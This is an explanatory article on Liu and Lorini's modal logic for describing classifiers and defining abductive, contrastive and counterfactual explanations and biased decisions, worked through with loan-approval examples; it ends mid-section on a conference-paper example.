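# Liu and Lorini's modal logic of classifiers and their explanations

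## Why describe a classifier in modal logic, and how is it done?

A classifier is a procedure that takes a description of a case and returns one label from a fixed list. Spam filters are classifiers, and so is the software a bank uses to approve or refuse loan applications. Many classifiers produced by machine learning are hard for anyone to read, so a refused applicant may not know why. Researchers in explainable AI try to explain such decisions. Some use formal logic, treating the classifier as a mathematical function and defining exactly what counts as an explanation of one of its outputs.

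Xinghan Liu and Emiliano Lorini, two logicians in Toulouse, built a modal logic for this purpose, using operators for necessity and possibility. The first version, *A Logic for Binary Classifiers and their Explanation* (2021), appeared at the CLAR conference. A companion paper at the WoLLIC conference, *A Logic of "Black Box" Classifier Systems* (2022), covers classifiers that a person knows only in part. *Modelling and explaining legal case-based reasoners through classifiers* (2022), written with Antonino Rotolo and Giovanni Sartor for the JURIX conference in December 2022, applies the logic to legal precedent. The main presentation of the logic is a journal article, *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2023), which extends the 2021 paper to classifiers with infinitely many inputs and classifiers for which some combinations of inputs cannot occur.

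### Alice's loan

The bank in Liu and Lorini's running example records whether each applicant is male (male), lives in the city centre (centre), has a job (employed) and owns property (owner). These four yes/no inputs are the classifier's *features*. An *instance* is one combination of answers to all four, usually written as the set of features that are true. Alice is a woman who lives in the city centre, has a job and owns no property, so her instance is {centre, employed}. A *term* is a conjunction of features and negated features, such as ¬male ∧ ¬owner ("not male and not owner"), and it may describe all or part of an instance.

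The bank accepts an applicant exactly when the applicant is employed and is either male or an owner. Alice has the job but meets neither of the other two conditions, and the bank turns her down. Address makes no difference to anyone, so eight rows are enough to set out the whole classifier:

| male | employed | owner | decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | refuse |
| no | no | yes | refuse |
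| no | yes | no | refuse (Alice) |
| no | yes | yes | accept |
| yes | no | no | refuse |
| yes | no | yes | refuse |
| yes | yes | no | accept |
| yes | yes | yes | accept |

A Boolean function maps yes/no inputs to a yes/no output. Propositional logic, the logic of "not", "and" and "or", can express every Boolean function with finitely many inputs by describing each accepting row with a term and joining the terms with "or". For the bank, the result shortens to employed ∧ (male ∨ owner). At the start of the 2021 paper, Liu and Lorini consider the objection that a richer language is therefore unnecessary, and reply that the move to modal logic is natural and fruitful.

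The case for calling modal logic "natural" rests on the questions Alice is likely to ask, such as whether the bank would have refused her at any address, or accepted her if she had owned the flat. Both questions are about what happens to the decision when some features vary and others stay fixed. The formula employed ∧ (male ∨ owner) contains all the information needed to answer them, but the answers are not themselves formulas of propositional logic, so one has to reason about the formula from outside the logic. In a modal language the answers are formulas, which one can negate, combine and nest.

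This idea has precedents in philosophy. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim held in 1948 that to explain an event is to derive it from general laws together with particular circumstances. For James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock, an explanation instead traces counterfactual dependence, or how the outcome would have differed had the circumstances been different. According to Woodward's *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, what matters about a generalization is whether it is invariant, meaning that it would still hold under a relevant class of changes. In a seminar talk at Imperial College, *Non-Classical Logics for Explanations in AI Systems*, Lorini (2022) quotes Woodward's remark that "invariance is a modal notion" and takes it as a reason to look beyond propositional logic.

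Liu and Lorini borrow somewhat less from Woodward than they appear to. Woodward is concerned with changes in the world, where changing one thing often changes others. Liu and Lorini vary the inputs of a fixed function, and their model doesn't represent the fact that a job might help Alice to buy a flat.

### The model and the language

Modal logic starts from a collection of possible situations, or "worlds", one of which is actual. A sentence is necessary if it is true in every world that counts as an alternative to the actual one, and possible if it is true in at least one of them. Here each world is an instance, like a row of the table above, and the classifier groups the instances by the decision it gives them.

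A *classifier model* is a pair C = (S, f). S is the set of instances that can occur, and f is a function that gives each instance in S one decision from a finite set Val. For the bank, Val is {0, 1}, with 1 for acceptance, but Val can contain more than two decisions. In an example from the 2021 paper, there are two features, p and q, and the decision is yellow when both are true, red when only q is true, and blue when q is false.

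The formulas of the language have the following grammar, where p is any feature, c any decision and X any finite set of features:

φ ::= p | t(c) | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | [X]φ

The formula t(c) means that the decision on the actual instance is c. The formula [X]φ means that φ holds at every instance that agrees with the actual one on the features in X. Its partner ⟨X⟩φ is short for ¬[X]¬φ, and means that φ holds at some such instance. The exact conditions for a formula to be true at an instance s are these:

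- p is true at s if p belongs to s.
- t(c) is true at s if f(s) = c.
- ¬φ is true at s if φ is not, and φ ∧ ψ is true at s if both φ and ψ are.
- [X]φ is true at s if φ is true at every s′ in S for which s ∩ X = s′ ∩ X.

The equation in the last line expresses agreement on X, since s ∩ X is the set of features in X that are true at s.

At Alice's instance, [{male, owner}]t(0) is true if the bank refuses everyone who, like her, is neither male nor an owner. Four instances fit that description: ∅ (every answer is no), {centre}, {employed}, and Alice's own, {centre, employed}. The bank refuses all four, so the formula is true, and no change of job or address would help a woman without property. In ⟨{centre, employed, owner}⟩t(1), only gender may vary, which leaves two instances to check, {centre, employed} and {male, centre, employed}. The bank refuses Alice but accepts the man, and one acceptance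 is enough to make this formula true as well. Liu and Lorini's definitions of explanation and bias use formulas of these two shapes.

The formula [{male}]male ∨ [{male}]¬male is true at every instance of every model, because [{male}] ranges only over instances with the same value for "male" as the actual applicant. In most modal logics, replacing "male" after the brackets with any other formula would give another logical truth. That fails here because the operator [X] fixes the features listed in X but need not fix the decision. If t(0) replaces "male" after the brackets, the result is false for Alice, since the bank refuses some women and accepts others.

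The larger X is, the fewer instances count as alternatives. When X is empty they all do, and [∅]φ means that φ holds throughout S. This universal operator obeys S5, the standard logic of necessity for the case where every world is an alternative to every other. It is also the only modal operator that the language strictly needs. For any subset Y of X, write cn(Y, X) for the term that makes the features in Y true and the remaining features of X false. Then [X]φ is equivalent to the conjunction, over all subsets Y of X, of

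cn(Y, X) → [∅](cn(Y, X) → φ)

With X = {male, owner}, there are four subsets and so four conjuncts. Three begin with a term that is false of Alice, so they hold trivially. The fourth begins with ¬male ∧ ¬owner, which is true of her. At Alice's instance, [{male, owner}]t(0) is therefore equivalent to [∅]((¬male ∧ ¬owner) → t(0)), which means that the bank refuses every woman who does not own property. [X] makes formulas shorter but adds no expressive power. The abbreviation is still useful, because with ten features in X the full conjunction has 1,024 conjuncts.

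The operator comes from the logic of games. It first appeared in the conference paper *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms* (2013), and *The Ceteris Paribus Structure of Logics of Game Forms* (Grossi, Lorini and Schwarzentruber, 2015) gives the axioms and the reduction that Liu and Lorini use. In the game setting, the features in X describe the moves of some of the players, and [X]φ means that those moves guarantee φ whatever the other players do. "Ceteris paribus" is Latin for "other things being equal", and Grossi, Lorini and Schwarzentruber credit the idea of applying it to games to Johan van Benthem, Patrick Girard and Olivier Roy. Van Benthem, Girard and Roy's logic of preference, in *Everything else being equal* (2009), is more general because it can hold equal the truth values of whole formulas, not only those of single atoms. Liu and Lorini add to this earlier work the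 function f and the formulas t(c), which express its output.

### Which instances can occur, and which features matter

The 2021 paper required S to be a *complete domain*, containing every combination of feature values. That is harmless for the four loan features, but a medical form with one box for "male" and another for "pregnant" would need an instance with both ticked. In the journal article, S may be any set of instances, so Liu and Lorini can leave that combination out. A model can then be complete for some features but not others. It is X-complete if every combination of values for the features in X occurs somewhere in S.

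The choice of S affects which formulas are true, because "possible" means possible within S. If {male, centre, employed} could not occur and were left out of S, ⟨{centre, employed, owner}⟩t(1) would be false for Alice, even though the bank's rule had not changed. Somebody has to decide what goes into S, because the logic does not determine it.

A related notion concerns which features settle the outcome. A classifier is *X-definite* if any two instances that agree on X receive the same decision. The bank's classifier is definite for {male, employed, owner}, since address is idle, but not for {male, owner}, since a man without property gets the loan only if he has a job. Liu and Lorini (2022), in *Logics for Binary-input Classifiers and Their Explanations*, a short overview of their work, write the property as a formula. For every decision c, it requires

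[∅](⟨X⟩t(c) → [X]t(c))

In words: wherever c is possible with X fixed, c is necessary with X fixed.

The 2021 paper notes that a complete domain with finitely many features always has a single smallest set of features that settles the decision. An incomplete domain may not have one. Suppose the owners in a town all live in the centre, nobody else lives there, and a bank lends to all owners and to nobody else. Ownership settles the decision, but so does address, and neither {owner} nor {centre} is a subset of the other. Nothing in this domain S determines which of the two the decision "really" depends on, even if the bank's software reads only one of them.

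With infinitely many features, there may be no finite set of them that determines a decision. An infinite list of features is an idealization, which can represent a setting where nobody has fixed the number of features in advance. Liu and Lorini's example is a classifier that gives 1 to the instance where every feature is true and 0 to each instance where exactly one feature is false. For any finite set X of features, some feature lies outside X, and switching it off in the all-true instance changes the decision while leaving everything in X as it was. This matters for explanation because a term is finite, so it may be too short to guarantee the decision.

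### The axioms

Liu and Lorini call their axiom system for finitely many features BCL, for Binary Classifier Logic. It extends propositional logic with four axioms that make [∅] an S5 operator:

- If φ and φ → ψ both hold at every instance, so does ψ.
- Whatever holds at every instance holds at the actual one.
- Whatever is necessary is necessarily necessary.
- Whatever is true is necessarily possible.

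Another axiom reduces [X] to [∅]. Two more ensure that the actual instance receives at least one decision and at most one. The last, Funct, makes the decision a function of the features, so if an instance receives c, every instance with the same complete description also receives c. The two rules of inference are modus ponens, which derives ψ from φ and φ → ψ, and a rule that allows [∅] to be put in front of anything already proved.

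Funct is needed in addition to the axioms for "at least one" and "at most one" because those constrain each world separately. The completeness proof uses a more general kind of structure, in which two worlds may have exactly the same features, and without Funct those two worlds could receive different decisions.

BCL is sound and complete for classifier models. Soundness means that every formula derivable from the axioms is true at every instance of every classifier model. Completeness means that every formula true at all instances of all classifier models can be derived. So if a general claim about classifiers can't be proved in BCL, some classifier is a counterexample to it. Neither result shows that a model fits the software a bank actually runs.

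The axiom Funct uses a complete description of an instance, which for Alice is ¬male ∧ centre ∧ employed ∧ ¬owner. With infinitely many features, this description would be an infinite conjunction, so the axiom can't be written as a formula, since formulas are finite. Liu and Lorini therefore drop the axiom and call the resulting logic WBCL, where W stands for "weak".

WBCL is complete for classifiers even though it omits the axiom Funct. Suppose that a formula φ is true at some world of a finite structure that violates Funct, so that two worlds have the same features but different decisions. Since φ mentions only finitely many features, infinitely many are left over. We can give each world its own feature from among these, true there and false everywhere else. No two worlds now agree on every feature, so the decision is again a function of the features, and φ is still true because it mentions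 none of the features we changed. A separate argument reduces infinite structures to finite ones. No formula of the language therefore distinguishes classifiers from structures that violate Funct.

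## How does the logic define an explanation and a biased decision?

An abductive explanation (AXp) of the bank's refusal is a minimal set of facts about Alice that guarantees it, whatever else is true of her. A contrastive explanation (CXp) is a minimal set of facts whose reversal would have got her the loan. Liu and Lorini took both notions from earlier research on explainable AI, wrote them as formulas, and used CXps to detect biased decisions. In the formulas below, Atm(λ) is the set of features in the term λ, and Atm₀ is the set of all features.

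### Abductive explanations

A term is an *implicant* of a decision if every instance that satisfies the term receives that decision. It is a *prime implicant* if, in addition, it has no superfluous part, so that dropping any one feature destroys the guarantee:

PImp(λ, c) = [∅](λ → (t(c) ∧ ⋀_{p ∈ Atm(λ)} ⟨Atm(λ) \ {p}⟩¬t(c)))

The ⋀ is a conjunction with one conjunct for each feature p in λ. Each conjunct means that if p may vary while the rest of λ stays fixed, some instance gets a decision other than c. The [∅] in front makes being a prime implicant a property of the whole classifier, not of any one applicant. Refusal by Alice's bank has two prime implicants, ¬employed and ¬male ∧ ¬owner.

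An AXp is a prime implicant that is true of the actual instance:

AXp(λ, c) = λ ∧ PImp(λ, c)

Alice has a job, so ¬employed drops out, and her only AXp is ¬male ∧ ¬owner.

Liu and Lorini's Proposition 5 replaces the claim about the whole classifier with one about the instances that resemble the actual one. AXp(λ, c) is equivalent to

λ ∧ [Atm(λ)]t(c) ∧ ⋀_{p ∈ Atm(λ)} ⟨Atm(λ) \ {p}⟩¬t(c)

The equivalence holds because when λ is true of Alice, the instances that satisfy λ are exactly those that match her on λ's features. For her, the middle part is the formula [{male, owner}]t(0) from the previous section, which is true. Both features are needed because the bank accepts a man with a job if only "no property" is fixed, and a woman with a job and a flat if only "not male" is fixed.

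The philosopher W. V. Quine introduced prime implicants in the 1950s to shorten Boolean formulas. Their use for explaining classifiers is recent, and the idea has several names. De Lima and Lorini (2024), in *Model Checking Causality*, trace this use to Shih, Choi and Darwiche, who called them "PI-explanations" in 2018. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva called them "abductive explanations" in 2019, after older work on abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to what would account for it. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, preferred "sufficient reasons".

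Darwiche and Hirth proved that every decision of a Boolean classifier has a sufficient reason. Liu and Lorini's Proposition 6 extends this to any classifier that is X-definite for some finite set X, even one with infinitely many features. One starts with a description of the actual instance on X, which guarantees the decision, and deletes features one at a time until deleting any more would lose that guarantee. The remaining description is an AXp. Without a finite X, there may be no finite description that guarantees the decision, which is why the all-true instance in the earlier infinite example has no AXp.

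### Contrastive explanations

The formula for a CXp keeps everything outside λ fixed and lets the features in λ vary:

CXp(λ, c) = λ ∧ ⟨Atm₀ \ Atm(λ)⟩¬t(c) ∧ ⋀_{p ∈ Atm(λ)} [(Atm₀ \ Atm(λ)) ∪ {p}]t(c)

In words, λ is true of the actual instance, and changing only λ's features can alter the decision, but only if all of them change.

Alice has two CXps, ¬male and ¬owner. The bank would accept a man with her job and address, and it would accept her if she owned a flat. The longer term ¬male ∧ ¬owner is not a CXp, because either change is enough by itself.

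Her neighbour Carla, also a woman without property, has no job. Carla's AXps are ¬employed and ¬male ∧ ¬owner, since each guarantees a refusal. Her CXps are ¬employed ∧ ¬male and ¬employed ∧ ¬owner, so she would avoid refusal only if she had a job and either owned a flat or were male.

In both women's cases, every AXp shares a feature with every CXp. This always holds, because if an AXp and a CXp had no feature in common, one could reverse the CXp's features without touching the AXp's. The decision would then have to both change, because of the CXp, and stay the same, because of the AXp. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, derive a stronger result, a *hitting-set duality*. The AXps are exactly the minimal sets of features that overlap every CXp, and the CXps are exactly the minimal sets that overlap every AXp. Alice's CXps are {male}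 and {owner}. The smallest set that overlaps both is {male, owner}, her AXp, and the minimal sets that overlap {male, owner} are {male} and {owner}.

Ignatiev and colleagues derive the duality from older results about inconsistent sets of formulas. The four facts about Alice, the bank's rule, and the false claim that the bank accepts her cannot all be true. An AXp is a minimal set of the facts that still contradicts the rule and the claim, and a CXp is a minimal set of the facts whose removal ends the contradiction. Existing algorithms for analysing inconsistency can therefore also find explanations. Ignatiev and colleagues also conclude that an AXp is harder to compute than a CXp, measured by the number of calls to a solver.

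It follows, as Marques-Silva (2022) states in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, that a feature occurs in some AXp exactly when it occurs in some CXp. Employment occurs in no AXp or CXp for Alice, although the bank's rule depends on it, because she already has a job and losing it would not have helped.

### Counterfactual explanations

"If Alice had owned a flat, the bank would have accepted her" is a counterfactual conditional. On David Lewis's account from 1973, such a sentence is true if its second part holds in the closest possible worlds where its first part holds. Liu and Lorini measure closeness by counting. The similarity of two instances, relative to a finite set of features X, is the number of features in X that have the same value in both. The conditional φ ⇒_X ψ is true if ψ holds at all the most similar instances where φ holds. It needs no new operator, because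 it abbreviates

⋀_{0 ≤ k ≤ |X|} (maxSim(φ, X, k) → ⋀_{Y ⊆ X, |Y| = k} [Y](φ → ψ))

Here maxSim(φ, X, k) means that φ can hold with k of the features in X unchanged, but not with more than k:

maxSim(φ, X, k) = ⋁_{Y ⊆ X, |Y| = k} ⟨Y⟩φ ∧ ⋀_{Y ⊆ X, |Y| > k} [Y]¬φ

When there are finitely many features and X contains them all, Liu and Lorini write simply φ ⇒ ψ.

For Alice, the conditional (male ∨ owner) ⇒ t(1) is true because the bank accepts both of the closest instances where the condition holds. Each keeps three of her four values. One differs from her only in gender, and the other only in owning a flat. Counting shared values gives every feature equal weight, so a change of gender is as remote as a change of address. The count also depends on how the bank designed its form, because recording the address as two features instead of one could double the distance of a move.

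In his 2022 talk Lorini defined a counterfactual explanation of c as a condition φ for which t(c) ∧ (¬φ ⇒ ¬t(c)) is true. The decision is c, and it would have been different had φ failed. Proposition 7 of the journal article relates this idea to CXps. Write λ̄ for the term that reverses every part of λ, so that the reversal of ¬male ∧ ¬owner is male ∧ owner. The proposition has two halves, the second of them for a single feature or negated feature l:

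- CXp(λ, c) → (t(c) ∧ (λ̄ ⇒ ¬t(c)))
- CXp(l, c) ↔ (t(c) ∧ (¬l ⇒ ¬t(c)))

The one-way implication holds because an instance satisfying λ̄ must differ from the actual one on all of λ's features. If λ is a CXp, some instance differs on exactly those features and gets another decision, and no instance satisfying λ̄ can be closer to the actual one.

The converse fails for longer terms. Liu and Lorini's counterexample has two features, p and q, and the classifier assigns 0 to the instance {p, q} and 1 to {p}, {q} and ∅. Reversing both features at {p, q} changes the decision, so p ∧ q counts as a counterfactual explanation. It is not a CXp, because a CXp is a counterfactual explanation in which every reversal is necessary, and here reversing either feature alone would change the decision.

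Proposition 7 reverses every part of the term, rather than negating the term as a whole. Carla's CXp ¬employed ∧ ¬owner shows the difference. Reversing both parts would give her a job and a flat, and the bank would accept her. But the *negation* of the term is true if she has either one. In the closest instances where it is true, she has only one, and the bank refuses her in either case. So under Lorini's 2022 definition, which uses negation, Carla's CXp is not a counterfactual explanation. For a term with a single feature, reversal and negation are the same.

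### Biased decisions

Liu and Lorini divide the features into protected ones, PF, and unprotected ones, NF. A decision is biased if changing protected features alone could alter it:

Bias(c) = t(c) ∧ ⟨NF⟩¬t(c)

Suppose gender and address are protected, so that PF = {male, centre} and NF = {employed, owner}. The bank's refusal of Alice is biased, because the bank accepts a man who has a job and no property. This test may differ from the legal test for discrimination.

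By Proposition 8, a decision c is biased exactly when it has a CXp that uses only protected features. Such a CXp supplies an instance that differs from the actual one only in protected features and gets another decision, so c is biased. Conversely, if c is biased, there is at least one instance of this kind. At least one of these instances has a minimal set of differences, meaning that no other such instance differs on only part of that set. Those differences form a CXp. Liu and Lorini's printed proof omits this minimality step, but the result stands. For Alice, the CXp is ¬male.

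Liu and Lorini's worked example contains the formulas CXp(male, 0) and ¬male ⇒ t(1). These are misprints for CXp(¬male, 0) and male ⇒ t(1), since Alice is not male and the bank did not accept her.

Darwiche and Hirth had tested for bias with AXps, counting a decision as biased if and only if every AXp (sufficient reason) for it contains a protected feature. The two tests agree because of the duality. If some CXp uses only protected features, every AXp shares a feature with it and so contains a protected feature. Conversely, if every AXp contains a protected feature, the unprotected features alone do not determine the decision, so some change to the protected features will alter it.

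An example from Darwiche and Hirth shows why one has to check *every* AXp. A college admits an applicant, Lisa, for two sufficient reasons, {G, E} and {G, R}, where only R is protected. Her admission is unbiased because G and E guarantee it regardless of R. The CXps of her admission are {G} and {E, R}, and neither consists of protected features alone. The classifier is still biased, since it can make a biased decision about somebody else. Lorini expresses this by putting ⟨∅⟩ in front of the claim that some decision is biased. Similarly, Alice's bank is biased, but its refusal of Carla is not, because it would also refuse a man without a job.

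### Two corrections

Propositions 7 and 8 need small repairs. Both objections below come from working through the definitions, not from a publication, and a reader can check them by hand.

Liu and Lorini count ⊤, the conjunction of no features, as a term. When λ is ⊤, the last part of the definition of a CXp vanishes and the middle part becomes ⟨Atm₀⟩¬t(c), which means only that the actual decision is not c, because every feature is fixed. CXp(⊤, 1) is therefore true of Alice, whom the bank refused. Proposition 7 would then imply that the bank accepted her, and Proposition 8 that this acceptance was biased. Excluding ⊤ from CXps removes the problem.

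The exclusion should not extend to AXps. If a bank refuses everybody, ⊤ is rightly the only AXp of a refusal, because no fact about the applicant made any difference. De Lima and Lorini's 2024 paper requires all terms to be non-empty. Under its definition of an AXp, a term with one literal then has no smaller term that could rule it out, so any true literal is an AXp of whatever holds necessarily. At the bank that refuses everybody, Alice's address would explain her refusal even though it made no difference.

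The other objection concerns single features. Liu and Lorini assert the second half of Proposition 7 for all classifier models, including those where some combinations of features cannot occur, but it fails for some of these. Let S contain only {p, q} and ∅, with f({p, q}) = 0 and f(∅) = 1. The closest instance to {p, q} without p is ∅, where the decision differs, so p is a counterfactual explanation at {p, q}. It is not a CXp there, because no instance in S differs from {p, q} in p alone. Liu and Lorini's proof assumes that such an instance exists, which holds in a complete domain, as in the 2021 paper.

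The counterexample can occur in ordinary data. A question with three possible answers, such as which salary band someone is in, becomes three yes/no features, exactly one of which is true. None of them can change alone, so none is a CXp by itself, but any of them may be a counterfactual explanation.

### Features with more than two values

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, consider features with several values. In one example, a classifier chooses an outing from the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. On a freezing day it chooses the cinema for a friend who likes reading. If the friend liked skiing, it would choose the mountain, but if the friend liked climbing, it would still choose the cinema. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) gives the usual definition of a CXp for such features, as a minimal set of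 features that can change the decision by taking *some* other values. "Reading" is a CXp under this definition, but the CXp doesn't show which other activity would change the decision.

Amgoud and Cooper class Liu and Lorini's CXps as "necessary reasons", parts of an instance whose absence changes the decision. They judge CXps reliable when all features are binary, but useless to a human user in the general case, where a CXp guarantees only that some change to those features would alter the decision, without identifying it. Recoding the answers as yes/no features and leaving impossible combinations out of S weakens this criticism. The CXp for the cinema is then reading ∧ ¬skiing, which identifies the change. However, the explanation is longer, and each alternative that changes the decision needs a separate one.

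Their main results show that no method of counterfactual explanation can satisfy certain combinations of nine axioms, or desirable properties. For instance, no method can do all four of these: always return an explanation, never return an empty one, use only facts true of the person concerned, and give the same explanations to everybody who receives the same decision. Alice's bank refuses both Alice and a man without a job who owns a flat outside the centre. The two have no feature value in common, so no non-empty explanation is true of both. At this bank, CXps satisfy the first three requirements but not the fourth.

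It is also impossible in general to always return an explanation, use only facts true of the person, and guarantee that *every* way of changing those facts alters the decision. The outing classifier has no such explanation for the friend who likes reading. But Liu and Lorini restrict inputs to yes/no features, so each feature has only one other value. With a complete domain, CXps therefore meet all three requirements whenever the classifier gives more than one decision.

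### Why this and not that?

A CXp identifies what would have to change, but not why the changed instance would get its decision. *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025), which Liu co-authored, defines an explanation that covers both the actual outcome and the alternative. Given an instance, its actual outcome P and an alternative Q, the explanation consists of three formulas, θ, θ′ and a shared context χ. The instance satisfies θ ∧ χ, which guarantees P and not Q, while θ′ ∧ χ guarantees Q and not P. The three formulas must be as short as possible in total, with as much as possible in χ.

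For Alice, one solution is θ = ¬male, θ′ = male and χ = employed ∧ ¬owner (exchanging gender and property gives another). Among applicants with a job and no property, the bank refuses women and accepts men. Her job appears in χ, although it is in none of her AXps or CXps, because being a man would not guarantee acceptance without a job.

Geibinger and colleagues also define a variant in which θ ∧ χ must describe the actual instance completely. They prove that if Q is "not P", the features that change in this variant form a CXp of the smallest possible size. Ordinary CXps are minimal only in the sense that no smaller part of them suffices, so one CXp may have two features and another five. This variant would exclude the five-feature CXp, even if it were the only change a person could make.

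### Explanations in causal models

Liu and Lorini acknowledge that a classifier is a very simple causal system, with inputs, one output and nothing in between. De Lima and Lorini's 2024 framework allows intermediate steps. It represents causal information as a set of propositional rules, which may be incomplete, and its operators describe what would be necessary after adding or removing rules. Defining AXps requires only the plain necessity operator, which leaves the rules unchanged. Defining an *actual cause*, a notion de Lima and Lorini take from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, requires interventions, which replace the rule for a variable with a fixed value.

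Liu and Lorini illustrate this with a standard puzzle in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so otherwise. The two throws are symmetrical in a classifier that takes them as inputs. Each throw is an AXp of the shattering, and the only CXp is the two together. The causal model also has variables for whose rock hits the bottle. If Suzy doesn't throw and we hold fixed that Billy's rock doesn't hit, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is an actual cause and Billy's is not.

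This kind of model could also include a rule that Alice's job leads to her owning a flat, a link that classifier models leave out.

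## What can be explained when the classifier or the applicant is only partly known?

The definitions of AXp and CXp take the function f as given. Refused applicants may know a few things about the bank's rule, but they seldom know all of it. Liu and Lorini argue in their 2022 paper on black boxes that a propositional formula cannot express such partial knowledge, because it expresses a Boolean function either completely or not at all. They describe a black box by the set of all classifiers it might be, given what a person knows.

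### A set of candidate classifiers

A *multi-classifier model* is a pair Γ = (S, Φ). As before, S is the set of instances that can occur. Φ is a set of functions that each assign a decision to every instance in S. One of these functions is the bank's actual classifier, but the person cannot tell which. If Φ has only one member, the classifier is a white box.

Whether a formula is true now depends on an instance s and a classifier f. One can picture a grid with a column for each instance and a row for each classifier in Φ. The language has an operator for each direction:

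- □Iφ is true at (s, f) if φ is true at (s′, f) for every instance s′ in S.
- □Fφ is true at (s, f) if φ is true at (s, f′) for every classifier f′ in Φ.

□I ranges over the instances in a row. It is the same as the universal operator [∅], so [X] can again be defined as an abbreviation. □F ranges over the classifiers in a column and expresses knowledge about the classifier. For example, □F t(c) means that the person knows that the decision on the actual instance is c. The duals ◇I and ◇F mean "at some instance" and "for some classifier".

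Liu and Lorini call the resulting system PLC, for Product modal Logic of binary-input Classifiers. Both operators are S5 modalities, and their order doesn't matter, so □F□Iφ is equivalent to □I□Fφ. The axioms p → □Fp and ¬p → □F¬p keep the features fixed while the classifier varies, so the person knows everything about the applicant and is ignorant only about the rule. With the earlier axioms for decisions, PLC is sound and complete for finitely many features.

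When there are infinitely many features, Liu and Lorini drop the axiom Funct and reuse their earlier trick of giving each world its own feature. This step fails as printed, because two worlds that differ only in the classifier must share all their features. The result still holds, because a standard theorem about products of S5 lets us first rearrange the structure into a full grid and then give a new feature to each column instead of each world.

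An explanation is *subjective* if it is correct for every classifier in Φ:

SubPImp(λ, c) = □F PImp(λ, c)

SubAXp(λ, c) = □F AXp(λ, c)

### Bob's refusal

In his 2022 talk, Lorini uses the example of a bank that records whether an applicant has a permanent job (pe), a monthly salary above €3,000 (sa) and EU citizenship (eu). Bob has only the salary, so his instance is {sa}, and the bank refuses him. He also knows that the bank refuses everyone who has neither a permanent job nor a salary above €3,000, and that it accepts everyone with a permanent job.

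Three features make eight instances, and there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to give each of them a Yes or a No. Bob's own refusal settles {sa}. The rule about people with neither job nor salary settles ∅ and {eu}, and the rule about permanent jobs settles four more. That leaves only {sa, eu}, an applicant just like Bob but with EU citizenship, and so two of the 256 classifiers:

| applicant | f₁ | f₂ |
|---|---|---|
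| permanent job, whatever else | Yes | Yes |
| neither permanent job nor good salary | No | No |
| good salary only (Bob) | No | No |
| good salary and EU citizenship, no permanent job | Yes | No |

If the bank uses f₂, the AXp of Bob's refusal is ¬pe, since nobody without a permanent job gets a loan. If it uses f₁, ¬pe is not enough, and the AXp is ¬pe ∧ ¬eu. That term also guarantees refusal under f₂, but it is not an AXp there because ¬eu is superfluous. No term is an AXp under both classifiers, so Bob has no subjective explanation. By contrast, every decision of a white-box classifier with finitely many features has an AXp.

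Bob still knows that ¬pe ∧ ¬eu is sufficient for refusal, because it is sufficient under both candidates. In a finite setting, anyone who knows a decision knows at least one sufficient condition for it, the full description of the instance. But Bob doesn't know whether ¬pe ∧ ¬eu is minimal, which here means he doesn't know whether his citizenship played any part.

Bob also knows one way to get the loan, even if he doesn't know whether his citizenship counts against him. A permanent job would have changed the decision under both f₁ and f₂, so □F CXp(¬pe, No) is true. The 2022 paper has no subjective version of the CXp, but Liu and Lorini remark in the journal article that all their notions of explanation generalize to black boxes.

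### Learning about the classifier

New information removes candidates from Φ. For this Liu and Lorini add an operator [φ], where φ is a formula and not a set of features. It discards every classifier for which φ fails at some instance, leaving

Φ^φ = {f′ ∈ Φ : φ is true at (s′, f′) for every s′ in S}

The formula [φ]ψ is true at (s, f) if □Iφ is false there, or if ψ is true at (s, f) after Φ^φ replaces Φ. The clause about □Iφ restricts the operator to true information. If the actual classifier violates φ, [φ]ψ holds trivially for every ψ, so the operator cannot represent a bank that misleads its customers. The operator resembles those of public announcement logic, where an announcement eliminates possible worlds, but here S stays the same, so learning about the rule never rules out an applicant. The operator adds no expressive power, since reduction axioms turn every formula containing it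 into an equivalent one without it.

Suppose that citizenship is a protected feature and that Bob learns that the classifier is biased. Lorini writes this as GBias, which means that the classifier makes a biased decision on at least one instance. Under f₁ the bank refuses Bob and accepts an EU citizen who is otherwise like him, whereas f₂ ignores citizenship. The update discards f₂, and

[GBias] SubAXp(¬pe ∧ ¬eu, No)

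is true at Bob's instance when f₁ is the actual classifier. If the bank used f₂ and Bob learned that its classifier was *not* biased, he would be left with ¬pe. Either answer to the question about bias would give him an explanation.

If Bob could run the bank's software on {sa, eu}, that single query would also identify the classifier, and the logic can treat its result as one more update. The best-known methods for explaining black boxes rely on many such queries. LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), runs the classifier on altered copies of an instance and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving most weight to the copies nearest the original. SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), gives each feature a number for its contribution to one prediction, and a version called Kernel SHAP estimates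 those numbers from repeated runs of the model.

An *anchor* is closer to an AXp. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) define it in *Anchors* as a rule that holds of the instance and keeps the prediction the same with high probability, at least 95% in their experiments. Because high probability is not certainty, an anchor can omit the feature on which the bank is biased, whereas every AXp of a biased decision contains a protected feature. Under f₁, for example, "no permanent job" could pass as an anchor for Bob's refusal if well-paid EU citizens made up less than 5% of the sampled applicants without a permanent job.

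*Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) also objects that Anchors, as a heuristic, guarantees neither correctness nor minimality. AXps provide certainty, but according to *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026), they are often too large to be practical, so recent research has moved towards probabilistic versions.

### A paper submitted to a conference

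The 2022 paper has an example with more candidates. Software accepts (1) or rejects (0) conference papers according to whether they are significant (si), original (or), clear (cl) and anonymous (an). An author knows three rules:

- The software accepts any paper with all four qualities.
- If it accepts a paper, it also accepts any paper with the same qualities and more.
- It rejects every paper that is not anonymous.

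The following counts of the classifiers that satisfy these rules are calculated from the definitions and can be checked by hand. Liu and Lorini do not give these counts.

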